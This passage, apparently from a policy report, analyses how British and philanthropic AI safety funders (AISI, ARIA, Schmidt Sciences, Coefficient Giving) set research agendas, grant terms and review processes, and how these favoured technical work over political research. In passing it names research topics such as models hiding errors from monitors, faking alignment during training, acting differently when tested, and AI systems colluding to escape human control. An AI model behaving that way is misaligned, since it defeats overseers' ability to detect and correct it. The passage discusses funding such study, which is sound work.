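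It is reasonable for AISI's alignment fund not to pay for research on housing policy, since a government can run separate funds for separate problems. The narrowing matters only if the broader fund disappears.

### Who chose the projects

In the first programme, AISI left most of the reviewing to others. Two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, administered the peer review, and the first-stage reviewers came from outside UKRI and AISI. AISI warned applicants that it might choose the shortlist partly at random, which would have made it harder to favour familiar kinds of project. An expert panel then assessed the shortlisted bids, and AISI made the final choice based on the panel's recommendations and "in line with the programme's objectives".

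UKRI's councils for the social sciences and for the arts and humanities were not delivery partners. This may have influenced who heard about the call and who reviewed the applications, though EPSRC could have recruited reviewers from any field.

For the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project, AISI's researchers were involved much earlier. AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", an expert who helped revise the proposal before the final assessment. In the Alignment Project, sponsors could help clarify the scope and objectives, comment on the methods and risks, match the budget to the work and check the finished application.

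Those sponsors also did the first round of reviewing. Applicants sent a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and up to 500 on the deliverables and timetable. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required each proposal to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and a team likely to deliver. An actionable project needed "clear, tangible outputs", and applicants had to consider how it matched the needs of industry or regulators. A political philosopher could describe the outputs of a project, but would find it harder than an engineer to identify an industry that needs them.

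After the revisions, a separate panel reviewed the full proposals and a selection board chose among them. The AI Security Institute kept sponsors off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since people who have helped write a proposal usually want it to win. Funders in the coalition could also score applications by their own criteria.

| Rule | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
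|---|---|---|---|
| Who could lead | Researchers at UK organisations | Universities and non-profits worldwide | Universities, non-profits and companies worldwide |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000–£200,000 | £50,000–£1m, sometimes more |
| First review | Outside peer reviewers | AISI | AISI research sponsors |
| Help with the full proposal | General advice | Sponsor, typically 4–6 weeks | Sponsor, 3–4 weeks |
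| Final choice | AISI, after a panel's advice | AISI | Selection board, after a separate panel |

The separate panel is a safeguard against favouritism, but it comes late in the process. It could not revive ideas the sponsors had already rejected, and the sponsors made most of the cuts, reducing AISI's pool of more than 800 applications to 101. The panel also could not tell what a shortlisted team had planned to study before the sponsor commented. If AISI steered anyone's research through selection, it most likely did so in the first weeks, during the sponsors' review.

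The sponsor may still have steered the research only slightly. Fixing a budget and asking for a clearer timetable does not change a project's topic. Comparing each expression of interest with the final proposal would show whether the research question had changed or only its description. The comparison would have to cover the planned methods as well as the wording, because applicants had a strong incentive to adopt their sponsor's vocabulary.

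### Terms that suit a laboratory

Suppose two teams win grants from the Alignment Project. One tests whether an AI model can catch another model hiding errors in code. The other plans to interview 40 officials and obtain internal records to find out whether officials can really overrule an AI system that their office depends on. The second project is about human control of AI, so it might pass the relevance test.

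AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general, though neither range was a strict limit. It preferred projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement but would allow time for recruitment. The code team can probably start immediately if it already has a doctoral student and some software. Four months is enough for a useful set of experiments.

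The interview team needs ethics approval before it can speak to anyone. AISI handled this case by case, and funders could let the grant start conditionally or make the team wait for approval. British public bodies have 20 working days to answer a freedom of information request, and a refusal can lead to a long appeal. By the time the team has obtained its records and found 40 officials willing to be interviewed, a six-month grant could be nearly over. A 24-month grant from another member of the coalition would largely solve this problem.

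As in the Challenge Fund, AISI paid monthly in arrears against milestones, and it would consider a single advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. Milestones based on results are hard to schedule for historians, who can spend weeks in an archive and find nothing, and for legal researchers, who may have to wait for a court to rule. They can set milestones based on effort, such as finishing ten interviews, but these fit awkwardly with a call for tangible outputs. Payment in arrears is also a problem for small organisations, whatever their methods, because they have to pay salaries before they receive the money.

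AISI originally planned to pay Challenge Fund grantees at the end of the project, once it had approved a final report, with part-payments only in some cases. It switched to monthly payments three months after the launch because applicants had complained about cash flow.

For the Alignment Project, AISI accepted research papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes. Of these, lawyers and historians would normally produce only papers. That is enough for a legal scholar planning an article, but little use to someone writing a book, as historians and political theorists often do for their main work.

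Some of the rules made it harder to move into the field. AISI invited applications from researchers who "may have never considered this topic before", but it would not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the skills already. It also warned people changing careers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. An economist who can apply existing mathematical tools to alignment will manage under these rules, but a political theorist who would first have to learn machine learning probably won't. The six-week application window, mostly in August, also favoured people who already had a plan.

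AISI barred grantees from spending grant money on lobbying, whether by an outside firm or their own staff. Policy research is still allowed, so a team could publish a paper recommending a new law, but couldn't use the grant to pay someone to press ministers to adopt it. The rule is more of a problem for charities that combine research with advocacy, which would have to account for the two separately.

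The rules on publication could matter more for political research. Under the systemic grants, researchers had to make every reasonable effort to share their results publicly and release any software under an open-source licence. For the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it would settle any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder, and advised applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. A delay is inconvenient for a team with a new training method, but a team studying how AI companies influence government could have to ask a government institute or an AI company about publishing criticism of that same body. AISI gave no indication that it would block such work, but a cautious scholar might prefer to apply to a research council.

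Some terms help researchers who work outside a laboratory. AISI covered all eligible costs, including salaries, travel and subsistence, so a team could charge for fieldwork. It stated no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between large teams and single researchers. Most of the restrictive terms look like ordinary precautions with public money, and AISI probably didn't write them with any discipline in mind. But the restrictive terms make a short experiment much easier to run than a study that depends on officials, courts or archives.

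### The Alignment Project's other funders

AISI began the Alignment Project with backing from Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The other original partners were Schmidt Sciences, UKRI, ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and two private funders, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, along with the Australian government's AI safety institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

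The new partners brought the extra £12 million, almost half of it from OpenAI. AISI announced them on the same day as the winning projects, more than six months after publishing the call, so OpenAI and Microsoft are unlikely to have influenced the call's two questions. Anthropic and Amazon were partners from the start and could have influenced them, although AISI had stated its interest in control and alignment months earlier in the Challenge Fund.

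The partners offered more than grants. Amazon Web Services supplied computing power for experiments AISI called "beyond typical academic reach", and private funders offered venture capital to companies. The full package was worth more to people doing technical work than the size of the grants suggests. The involvement of four large technology companies has also caused a dispute over independence.

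### Later rounds

AISI said in February 2026 that applications for the next round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August, it said on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer further academic grants. It gave no topics or dates for these.

In May 2026 AISI still listed the same three programmes on its grants page and was not taking applications for any of them, according to a copy of the page on Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that the government planned an additional £120 million for the institute in its October 2026 budget. That would pay for more than four programmes the size of the Alignment Project if AISI spent it all on grants, but the institute also has to pay for its own testing of AI models.

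The second phase of the systemic grants seems never to have run. The UK government had promised in 2024 to invite "more substantial proposals" after the first exploratory projects, and £4.5 million of the original £8.5 million remained for later phases. One of AISI's main measures of success for the first phase was finding directions for larger grants. Yet in May 2026 AISI mentioned only the "first 20 projects", which were under way. It may have been waiting for their results or may have moved the money to something else.

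When asked whether unsuccessful applicants for systemic grants could reuse their applications, AISI encouraged them to look for opportunities in the Alignment Project. A team with a proposal on making AI models more predictable in hospitals might have been able to reuse it there, but a team that wanted to study how market structure affects risk would have had to propose a different study.

The three funds offered about £36 million, including partners' contributions to the Alignment Project but only the first phase of the systemic grants. About £4 million of that, or 11%, was in the call that listed market structure, power dynamics and the labour market among its topics. If AISI had spent the remaining £4.5 million on a second phase, the share would have been 21%. Some of the Challenge Fund's money for societal resilience could reasonably be added to either figure. Even with the second phase,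 most of the money would have gone to calls about the behaviour and security of AI systems. Without a second phase, researchers who had begun exploratory work on broader questions had no larger AISI grant to apply for when their first one ended.

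## How ARIA put political questions inside a mathematical programme

On 15 October 2024, the day AISI opened its Systemic AI Safety Grants, ARIA invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to join Safeguarded AI, its £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees of safety. It asked them how groups should agree on acceptable risks, how to keep AI developers accountable, and how to share the gains justly. These questions were more openly political than anything in AISI's three calls. But ARIA mostly wanted answers that engineers could build into the technology, so its questions depended on how it expected the technology to work.

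### Proof instead of testing

David Dalrymple designed the programme because he doubted that evaluation could ever be enough. Testing a model on a finite list of questions can prove there is a problem if one answer is dangerous, but a clean set of answers gives little confidence about questions that weren't on the list. Attacks by expert testers have the same weakness and take up a lot of skilled people's time. ARIA wanted guarantees that would cover an infinite family of starting conditions, including ones nobody had tried. The largest of the four British programmes was therefore thoroughly technical, but it didn't aim to get academics to do more evaluation.

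One of ARIA's examples was balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. Grid operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil fuel plants ready even when renewable energy is available. Britain's National Grid spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. An AI controller might manage with fewer standby plants, but operators are reluctant to trust one that has only done well in tests. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, which describes a project in the programme, says industry has not adopted one promising method, in which many AI agents learn to coordinate, because it lacks safety guarantees.

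Under ARIA's plan, engineers and AI assistants would first write a "world model", a mathematical description of the grid's power stations, lines and demand, including the uncertainty about each. They would then write a safety specification, which states in the same mathematical language what the controller must not do. Another AI system would train the controller and search for a proof that it meets the specification. Nobody would have to trust the system that found the proof, because a small, simple program can check even a proof that was very hard to find.

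ARIA called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper". In one version, it would keep working after the controller was switched on. Before the controller shut down a gas plant, for example, the gatekeeper would have to certify that a simpler backup controller could still bring the grid back to a safe state. If the gatekeeper couldn't certify this in time, the backup would take over.

ARIA gave an example of a specification, which in slightly simplified notation is

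$$\Pr_{\omega}\big[\,\exists v\in V:\ H_v(\mathrm{AI},\omega)\ \wedge\ \neg H_v(\mathrm{nothing},\omega)\,\big]<10^{-4}$$

Here *V* is the set of people who count, *ω* is one possible outcome of uncertain events such as storms and breakdowns, and *H<sub>v</sub>* means that person *v* suffers harm. The formula requires less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the controller harms somebody who would have been fine if it had done nothing.

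Someone has to decide what each of these terms means. A four-hour power cut that spoils a freezer of food may or may not count as harm. ARIA's August 2024 revision replaced the example "Harmed" with "Injured", which would probably exclude the food. The meaning of "nothing" matters even more. If it means that nobody balances the grid, the grid would soon fail and most people would lose power anyway, so the controller would be responsible for very little under the formula. Comparing the controller with today's human operators would be a much stricter test. The formula also treats an accident that harms one person as no better than an equally likely one that harms a million.

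Dalrymple saw a danger in AI systems that provably obey any specification, because a great deal would depend on who writes the specification. ARIA warned that the people affected might not have enough say in it, so the programme included research on "sociotechnical" oversight.

ARIA also expressed its theory of international politics as a game, in which the main players in AI would agree to use very powerful systems only behind gatekeepers if this route to safety was fast and profitable enough. ARIA estimated that the players currently expected it to take 30 years of research and yield 3% of the profits of unconstrained AI, which would make an agreement undesirable to everyone. It hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, at which point cooperation would be rational. ARIA thus treated rivals' willingness to hold back as dependent on two figures that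 engineers could improve.

### What ARIA asked social scientists

In the first version of the programme, ARIA put the political research in the machine-learning strand and called it the "sociotechnical gate". ARIA wanted processes for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and make go/no-go decisions about any new deployment, release or publication. It also wanted the gate to assure "that benefits exceed risks in expectation". This moral standard is contestable because a plan can meet it while making some people much worse off.

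By August 2024, ARIA had dropped that phrase but kept the go/no-go decisions. It had renamed the work "sociotechnical integration" and moved it to the strand that was building the programme's tools. The move made the research easier for academics to join, because ARIA planned to fund several groups that would publish openly, whereas the machine-learning work would be done in one secure organisation and much of it would stay unpublished.

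Both versions of the plan included a diagram of the methods each strand would use. For the sociotechnical work, ARIA listed only social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. ARIA had therefore chosen a leading method months before it invited social scientists to apply.

The call itself was broader. ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. Even with six teams, the average award would be about £567,000, nearly three times AISI's maximum systemic grant. Applicants submitted proposals of at most four pages, and winners would report progress and costs quarterly. These terms suit interviews or legal research much better than AISI's monthly milestones do.

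ARIA listed five open problems:

- how representative groups can deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risks
- how to bargain when people's goals and tolerance for risk are irreconcilable
- how society can govern these systems legitimately, with proper representation, accountability and explanation
- how to make organisations that develop the technology take its effects on the public seriously, especially before a risky release or experiment
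- how to ensure that the benefits of automation are "justly redistributed across society" and that harms such as unemployment are reduced or balanced out

On the third problem, ARIA referred applicants to the philosopher Seth Lazar's work on AI, power and legitimate authority. It also suggested adapting the risk curves used in nuclear energy and aviation, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. Such curves would correct one fault in the example specification, because they let a regulator set a much stricter limit for accidents that kill a thousand people than for accidents that kill one.

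The last problem is a question of distributive justice. AISI had asked how to keep workers valuable to employers, but the word "justly" raises the question of what workers are owed. ARIA's one example of an answer was the more modest idea of insurance for particular sectors or occupations, ideally detailed enough for insurers and pension schemes to adopt. ARIA was also open to other proposals, including ones about how the technology should fit into existing democratic, legal and geopolitical structures.

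This list is good evidence that the new funders did not simply shut out questions of power and distribution. The restriction was in how ARIA judged the answers. It measured success by a project's ability to shape the design and deployment of Safeguarded AI systems during and after the programme. ARIA expected this influence to come through mathematical theories, algorithms, decision-making processes that organisations could legally adopt, or "crystallised philosophical or strategic insights".

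The last category left some room for people who don't use mathematics. A historian could study how the public gained some control over electricity companies and draw lessons for AI. Academics usually judge such work by whether the argument is sound, but to pass ARIA's test it also had to influence the people building or deploying Safeguarded AI. An excellent history book would fail if none of them acted on it, and a political philosopher who concluded that no company should run a grid with AI would pass only by persuading them.

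Dalrymple also directed the selection, with advice from reviewers inside and outside ARIA, and proposals had to advance the programme's goals. This helps a director assemble projects that fit together, but anyone who thought the whole programme was a mistake would have had to apply to its designer for funding.

If applicants behaved as they do in biomedicine, the first to apply would have been researchers whose work was already closest to the call. For much of this call, those were social choice theorists, who already write about politics in mathematics and could take part without changing their methods. A sociologist of energy poverty would have had to find a collaborator or write for an unfamiliar audience.

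### A political question as arithmetic

A social choice theorist might turn the question of who should decide what risk is acceptable into a question about how to combine people's preferences. Suppose an AI controller is about to take over balancing a region's grid, and its gatekeeper needs a limit on the chance that the controller causes a serious power cut in any year. One proposal is 1 in 10,000. A looser limit of 1 in 1,000 would let the operator close more standby plants and reduce most people's bills further.

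The table uses invented figures to show how much the average customer in each of three groups would gain compared with today's system. The gains are in pounds a year, after subtracting what that customer would pay to avoid any extra risk.

| Group | Looser limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Households | £90 | £60 |
| Small businesses | £200 | £100 |
| People who depend on medical equipment at home | £10 | £60 |
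| **Gains added together** | **£300** | **£220** |
| **Gains multiplied together** | **180,000** | **360,000** |

One reasonable rule is to add up the gains and choose the larger total, which favours the looser limit. Another comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It chooses the option with the largest value of

$$\prod_i (u_i-d_i)$$

where *u<sub>i</sub>* is what group *i* gets from an agreement and *d<sub>i</sub>* is what it gets if there is no agreement. Here the alternative to an agreement is today's system, so the gains in the table are already the differences the rule needs. Nash's rule favours the strict limit by two to one. Under addition, a large gain for businesses easily makes up for a tiny gain for medical users. Under multiplication that is much harder, because a group with almost nothing pulls the whole product down.

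The formal version makes it clear what people are disagreeing about. Anyone who defends the looser limit on the grounds of its total has to say why an extra £80 justifies leaving medical users with £10. The arithmetic also shows how each rule copes with exaggeration. If medical users overstated both of their figures tenfold, the totals would become £390 and £760, and the first rule would switch to the strict limit. Nash's rule would give the same answer as before, since both products would be ten times larger. (Exaggerating only one figure could still change its answer.)

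But the result depends on decisions that are not part of either rule. The table counts each group once. Suppose instead that each customer counts once, and that out of every 100 customers, 70 are households, 25 are small businesses and five depend on medical equipment. The looser limit then wins under both rules. Whoever decides whether medical users count as one group or as five individuals therefore decides the outcome under Nash's rule.

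The result also depends on which options are on the list. If each business paid £10 a year towards backup batteries, there would be £50 for each medical user. If a battery were worth £60 a year to its owner, all three groups would be better off with the looser limit and batteries than with the strict limit. This plan would win under both rules, but only if somebody had proposed it.

Nash's rule also assumes that every group can refuse the deal and keep today's system, but real customers can't take their electricity from a different grid. If the operator could impose the looser limit whenever talks failed, that limit would become the alternative to an agreement. Households and businesses would then lose by accepting the strict limit, so the looser one would remain. Medical users would have no influence over the result because they could no longer refuse, even though nobody's preferences had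 changed.

ARIA left room to study these decisions, since it asked about representation, accountability and legitimacy as well as bargaining. A team could have concluded that residents should vote on the limit, or that medical users should have a legal veto. The software would still need a number, and someone with authority would have to supply it. By November 2026, British politicians had not settled which risks were acceptable, a question ARIA's specifications depended on. That month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* put defining the harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps to fill in AI safety.

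### The share of the money

The £3.4 million call was 5.8% of the programme's £59 million, and a planned second phase of £1 million would bring the share to 7.5%. ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million (24%) for the software platform and its interfaces, and the planned machine-learning award was £18 million (31%).

That award also had a lot of political content. ARIA allowed applicants up to 40 pages to answer nine questions about their organisation, and only ten pages for five technical questions. Applicants had to explain how they would choose and replace board members, stop profit from overriding the mission, and make important features such as non-profit status as permanent as possible. These are questions about who controls a powerful AI developer. ARIA was willing to pay one organisation to put its answers into practice, rather than pay scholars to find out which answers work.

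Universities could not host the machine-learning work directly because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security, although a university could create or join a separate non-profit. Nearly a third of the £59 million was therefore closed to ordinary academic departments, which gave academics less incentive to take part than the full budget would suggest. The programme was overwhelmingly technical, since the sociotechnical call was about 8% of the remaining £41 million and a smaller share of the total.

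### The change of direction

When ARIA cancelled the £18 million award, Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants. In a November 2025 interview with ARIA, he recalled telling this to the agency's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed on a call soon afterwards. ARIA had asked social scientists to design ways for the public to share in go/no-go decisions about deploying AI systems, but senior staff made the programme's biggest no-go decision, which was about funding, in a couple of conversations. ARIA exists partly so that its directors can change course this quickly. Still, the contrast shows that the sociotechnical work was not yet a large part of how the programme ran.

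The cancellation also removed the intended users of two of the four kinds of output. The sociotechnical projects were due to start in March 2025, so they were probably less than halfway through at that point.

| Output | Intended use in the 2024 call | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theories | Problems for training the machine-learning strand's verification AI | Strand cancelled |
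| Algorithms | Part of the software platform and its interfaces | Platform expanded |
| Legally adoptable decision processes | Bylaws of the machine-learning organisation | Organisation lost its £18 million award |
| Philosophical or strategic insights | Decisions about Safeguarded AI | Still possible, under a new director |

ARIA said that contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same in the tools strand, which included the sociotechnical teams. The call had mentioned "similar R&D organisations" as possible users of the decision processes, so a legal team could offer its work to an AI company or another laboratory. But the team would have to persuade that organisation to adopt the rules, whereas ARIA could have made them a condition of an £18 million grant.

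ARIA next dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems such as grids and supply chains, and gave priority to cybersecurity. It again cited the pace of AI progress, which it said had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Existing projects could finish, and a few might get extensions. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a firewall mathematically proven to be secure, which could protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

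This change left fewer political questions in the specification. Households, businesses and medical users may want different limits on the risk of power cuts, but nearly all of them want a firewall that keeps attackers out. People disagree about some security questions, such as whether the police should have access to encrypted systems, but there are fewer conflicting preferences to combine than in the original plan for electricity grids.

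Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as programme director and published a new thesis in May 2026. She confirmed that the £18 million would go to the tools strand. She also wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had "become less likely", so ARIA would concentrate on making society more resilient. The plan to win rivals over by improving two numbers was no longer central to the programme.

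In the new thesis, ARIA kept its questions about legitimacy and shared benefit. It still wanted ways to combine the preferences of the people affected, and still asked how to spread the benefits of AI broadly and reduce its harms. It added contestability, meaning that people can challenge how institutions use the technology, which begins to address who can refuse. ARIA no longer listed the governance of AI developers as a separate problem, but it added a mostly technical question about how one organisation can trust another's proofs without seeing private data.

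ARIA wanted the specifications in this work to come close to what "affected publics would endorse on reflection". That standard is demanding, but a researcher could meet it without asking for those people's consent, by correctly predicting what they would accept after careful thought.

There was also no new money for these questions. In May 2026, ARIA described the tools strand as "fully funded", said the sociotechnical call was closed, and had only applications money left to allocate. The second sociotechnical phase was supposed to open around late 2026 and evaluate the technology's effects on society, which ARIA had excluded from the first phase because the technology did not exist yet. On 18 November 2026, ARIA listed only the cybersecurity call as open. It had not announced that the second phase was cancelled, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so a team funded in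 early 2027 would have less than a year to study those effects.

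## What Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving asked for

ARIA included political research in a mathematical programme, but Schmidt Sciences left it out of its safety programme from the start. Its draft agenda for the first round of grants, *SAFE-AI* (2024), excludes "non-technical aspects of AI safety, including ethics, policy, and governance research". Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) invited lawyers, policy researchers and scholars of international relations, but wanted them to work on catastrophes. A lawyer interested in the ordinary harms of AI therefore had little to gain from either funder.

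### Schmidt Sciences' first two calls

The 2024 agenda is mostly about flaws in benchmarks. Schmidt Sciences thought that few benchmarks had a clear scientific basis, and that models were improving so fast that even good benchmarks soon became too easy. It wanted general methods for building tests that would last. Applicants could study, for example, how to detect that a model has already seen a test's questions in training, or whether results from a small model also hold for a much larger one. Schmidt Sciences also planned to fund new benchmarks on problems that were keeping language models out of schools and hospitals, including inaccuracy, hate speech and breaches of privacy.

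Some technical subjects were out of scope too. Schmidt Sciences regarded red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses, as good engineering but not basic science. It left mathematical proofs of safety mostly to ARIA. It also excluded catastrophic risks, such as models helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks. This limit on the kind of harm was nearly the opposite of Coefficient Giving's.

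Schmidt Sciences could reasonably leave proofs to ARIA, which had a whole programme for them. For ethics, policy and governance, it promised "separate grantmaking efforts by us and others" but named no programme to fund them. When Schmidt Sciences later invited humanities projects that use AI, it excluded the same three subjects, along with projects mainly about the history or critique of AI. It again said that future rounds might cover them.

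In *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (March 2025), Schmidt Sciences asked a single question: what was the most critical technical safety problem or opportunity arising from inference-time computing? This is the technique behind "reasoning models", which do more computation while answering and usually write out intermediate steps. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $500,000 for 12 to 18 months of work. One suggested topic was whether the steps a model writes down are the ones that really led to its answer.

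Schmidt Sciences listed policy, regulation and governance first among the topics it excluded. It also excluded evaluations that focus on people, except for studies of how someone interacts with a reasoning model. The funder wanted results within 18 months, so invited applicants could explain how their existing staff and equipment would let them start quickly, which favours teams already doing similar work.

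### Larger grants for work on misalignment

For its 2026 Science of Trustworthy AI call, Schmidt Sciences raised the maximum grant at least tenfold. It set out three aims:

- to explain and forecast misalignment, including why models that behave well in training pursue the wrong goals in unfamiliar situations, under pressure or over long interactions
- to develop evaluations that hold up in real use, and interventions that change what a model learns and not just what it says
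- to oversee AI systems whose abilities exceed those of their human supervisors, and to reduce the risks that arise when many systems interact

The first tier pays up to $1 million and the second $1 million to $5 million or more, both over one to three years. The first listed criterion is fit with the research agenda, ahead of scientific quality. Schmidt Sciences prefers joint proposals from several lead researchers and laboratories. It also caps overheads, such as buildings and administration, at 10% of the grant. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which covers a later joint call with the same rule, explains that a $1 million award can include no more than $100,000 for overheads. Many universities charge government funders considerably more, so they may have to cover some overheads themselves.

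In the larger tier, Schmidt Sciences gives priority to projects that are "demonstrably a primary focus" for the lead researcher, a condition directly relevant to displacement. A researcher who audits welfare algorithms and writes about accountability could keep writing while working on a small evaluation grant, but that would be much harder with a $5 million project. Schmidt Sciences says it is most interested in the larger tier.

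Schmidt Sciences again excluded "Policy and AI governance". It excluded work on fairness, accountability and bias only if the work had no connection to the agenda's questions, so a study of whether a bias test predicts how a model treats real patients might qualify. One of the agenda's questions is about accountability, namely how to trace an AI agent's actions back to an authenticated person or organisation. Engineers could answer it with a system of digital identities, but whether the person identified should be liable is a legal question that falls under the excluded subject of policy and governance.

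The largest change since 2024 was in which harms Schmidt Sciences wanted studied. Misalignment and the oversight of superhuman systems were now central, and it no longer listed hate speech or privacy among its priorities. It also dropped its general exclusion of catastrophic risk, but still excluded some tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons or surviving without human help, when those tests required security clearance or access to dangerous materials. These changes came within two years, but all three calls excluded policy and governance.

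### What makes an evaluation valid

Schmidt Sciences warns that it is unlikely to fund benchmark proposals that lack a credible argument for the benchmark's validity. An evaluation has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and predictive validity if its results predict how a system behaves in real use.

Suppose a team wants to measure honesty and asks two models 500 factual questions. Model A gives 50 false answers and Model B gives 100, so A looks more honest. The team then repeats the questions in a neutral setting, where a false answer has no advantage. A correctly answers 30 of the 50 questions it had answered falsely, but B correctly answers only 5 of its 100, so most of B's errors came from ignorance. The original score had poor construct validity because it measured knowledge more than honesty. A better score would count only false answers to questions the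 model could answer correctly.

That better score could still have no predictive validity, meaning that it doesn't predict how honest a model will be in use. To find out, the team would have to deploy several models, for example as sales assistants, and count how often each one misleads a customer about a product. If the models with the best honesty scores mislead customers as often as the others, a company shouldn't use the test to decide which model to deploy. The scores might fail to predict behavior because models act differently when they can tell they are being tested. Schmidt Sciences also wants tests to stay informative after developers start training models to pass them, which many benchmarks don't.

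The funder's interest in evaluation is therefore more specific than the usual complaint suggests. It was discouraging the easiest kind of evaluation project, which is to write a new set of questions and publish a ranking of models. Construct validity comes from psychological testing, so psychologists and education researchers have relevant skills. Their methods could qualify them for a technical call, although it would not pay them to study politics.

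### Open Philanthropy's calls on what AI can do

In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. It wanted to know whether agents could soon replace people in large professions, cause massive destruction or greatly speed up research. Most existing benchmarks tested only whether a chatbot could answer questions.

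The funder looked for "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale. It thought construct validity was most likely if the tasks came from real jobs. To be consequential, a benchmark's hardest tasks should take an expert in a common and well-paid profession at least a few hours. A continuous scale would let researchers see progress long before an agent managed the hardest task. A programming benchmark, for example, might run from changing one feature of a small program to restructuring a large one, and give partial credit along the way. Grants ranged from $300,000 to $3 million.

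Open Philanthropy considered the risk that better benchmarks could speed up the development of dangerous AI, and decided that the benefits outweighed it. It excluded tests of a model's ethics or fairness, and of whether agents refuse harmful requests. It also excluded broader studies of AI's effects, but opened a second call for those at the same time.

Open Philanthropy's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs* invites randomised trials, opinion polls, interviews with companies that use AI, and expert forecasts. Social scientists could do all of these without learning to build anything. But the funder warned applicants from the start that it was more likely to reject these proposals than those for benchmarks, because it expected them to vary more in how well they served its priorities. It closed the call in May 2024 after funding $2 million in grants,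 compared with $25 million through its benchmarks call. A shortage of good proposals may explain some of the gap.

Both calls were about what AI systems would be able to do and how much effect they would have. None of the eight kinds of project suggested in the second call mentioned wages, though applicants could have included wages among the economic indicators the call requested. A trial showing that consultants finish work faster with a chatbot doesn't show whether the benefit goes to the consultants, their employer or the clients.

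### Twenty-one technical topics

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy issued its largest technical call, a *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research worth about $40 million. It is organised around the danger of misalignment and covers 21 research areas. Staff marked eight as favourites, including tests of whether a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training and whether several AI systems could work together to escape human control.

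They marked three other areas as having a high bar, and advised applicants to avoid them if they had a choice. One was conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, probably the easiest of the 21 areas for a philosopher to work on. Another was radically new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. They acknowledged in the call that one reason for the selection was that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with".

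Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had "barely thought about" these topics to apply, and at first asked for only 300 words. It also offered start-up money for new university laboratories, including to researchers who were still looking for a faculty job. Start-up money is a good way to steer research because it reaches people just as they are deciding what their students will work on. Its effect is hard to detect in publication records because someone starting a first laboratory has few earlier papers to compare with.

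### Law and policy, if they concern catastrophe

The funder ran a separate call for AI governance. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for this field, the six subject areas are:

- technical AI governance, including model evaluations and controls on computing power
- policy development, meaning government proposals detailed enough to debate and carry out
- frontier company policy, such as incident reporting and audits by outsiders
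- international AI governance, including cooperation between important states
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis and threat modelling, including forecasts of how quickly AI might advance

Only the first is mainly technical. Coefficient Giving would also fund legal analysis and "more traditional academic work", and it suggested, among other projects, historical case studies of how people had managed other dangerous or fast-moving technologies. Applicants could also argue that a popular policy was unworkable or unwise. This freedom of method made the call far better suited to historians and lawyers than any from AISI or Schmidt Sciences.

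Coefficient Giving would not fund governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Its main examples were people deliberately misusing advanced AI and humans losing control of it. The first criterion was whether a project could plausibly make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. Staff expected many strong applicants to disagree with them, but said familiarity with the funder's general outlook would probably help.

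The call defines the limit in two ways that don't quite match. After the sentence about catastrophic risk, it restates the requirement as addressing AI's impacts on the scale of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society profoundly. Permanent unemployment for a third of the workforce would surely be transformative, but not necessarily a catastrophe of the kind the funder describes. An economist studying it could reasonably think the project was eligible under the second definition but not the first.

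Grant size was another obstacle for some academics. A first grant was usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and the funder preferred that smaller projects apply elsewhere first. A think tank can easily use that much, but a law professor who wants a research assistant and a term without teaching probably needs less.

Coefficient Giving raised the bar for considering proposals in October 2024 because so many people had applied. It closed the call on 25 January 2026, saying it wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps themselves. It still expected its total giving on AI governance to grow in 2026. It said further calls were likely but gave no dates.

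Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, by the head of its AI governance team, explains the alternative. Staff decide what project the field needs, look for a suitable founder and persuade that person to take the money. The funder has more control than it would with a directed call, because it chooses the person as well as the topic. The gaps Coefficient Giving names, such as better systems for reporting AI incidents and technology for verifying treaties, mostly need people to run organisations, so few professors are likely to change their research because of them. But professors with their own ideas about AI governance lost a place to submit them.

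### Three proposals

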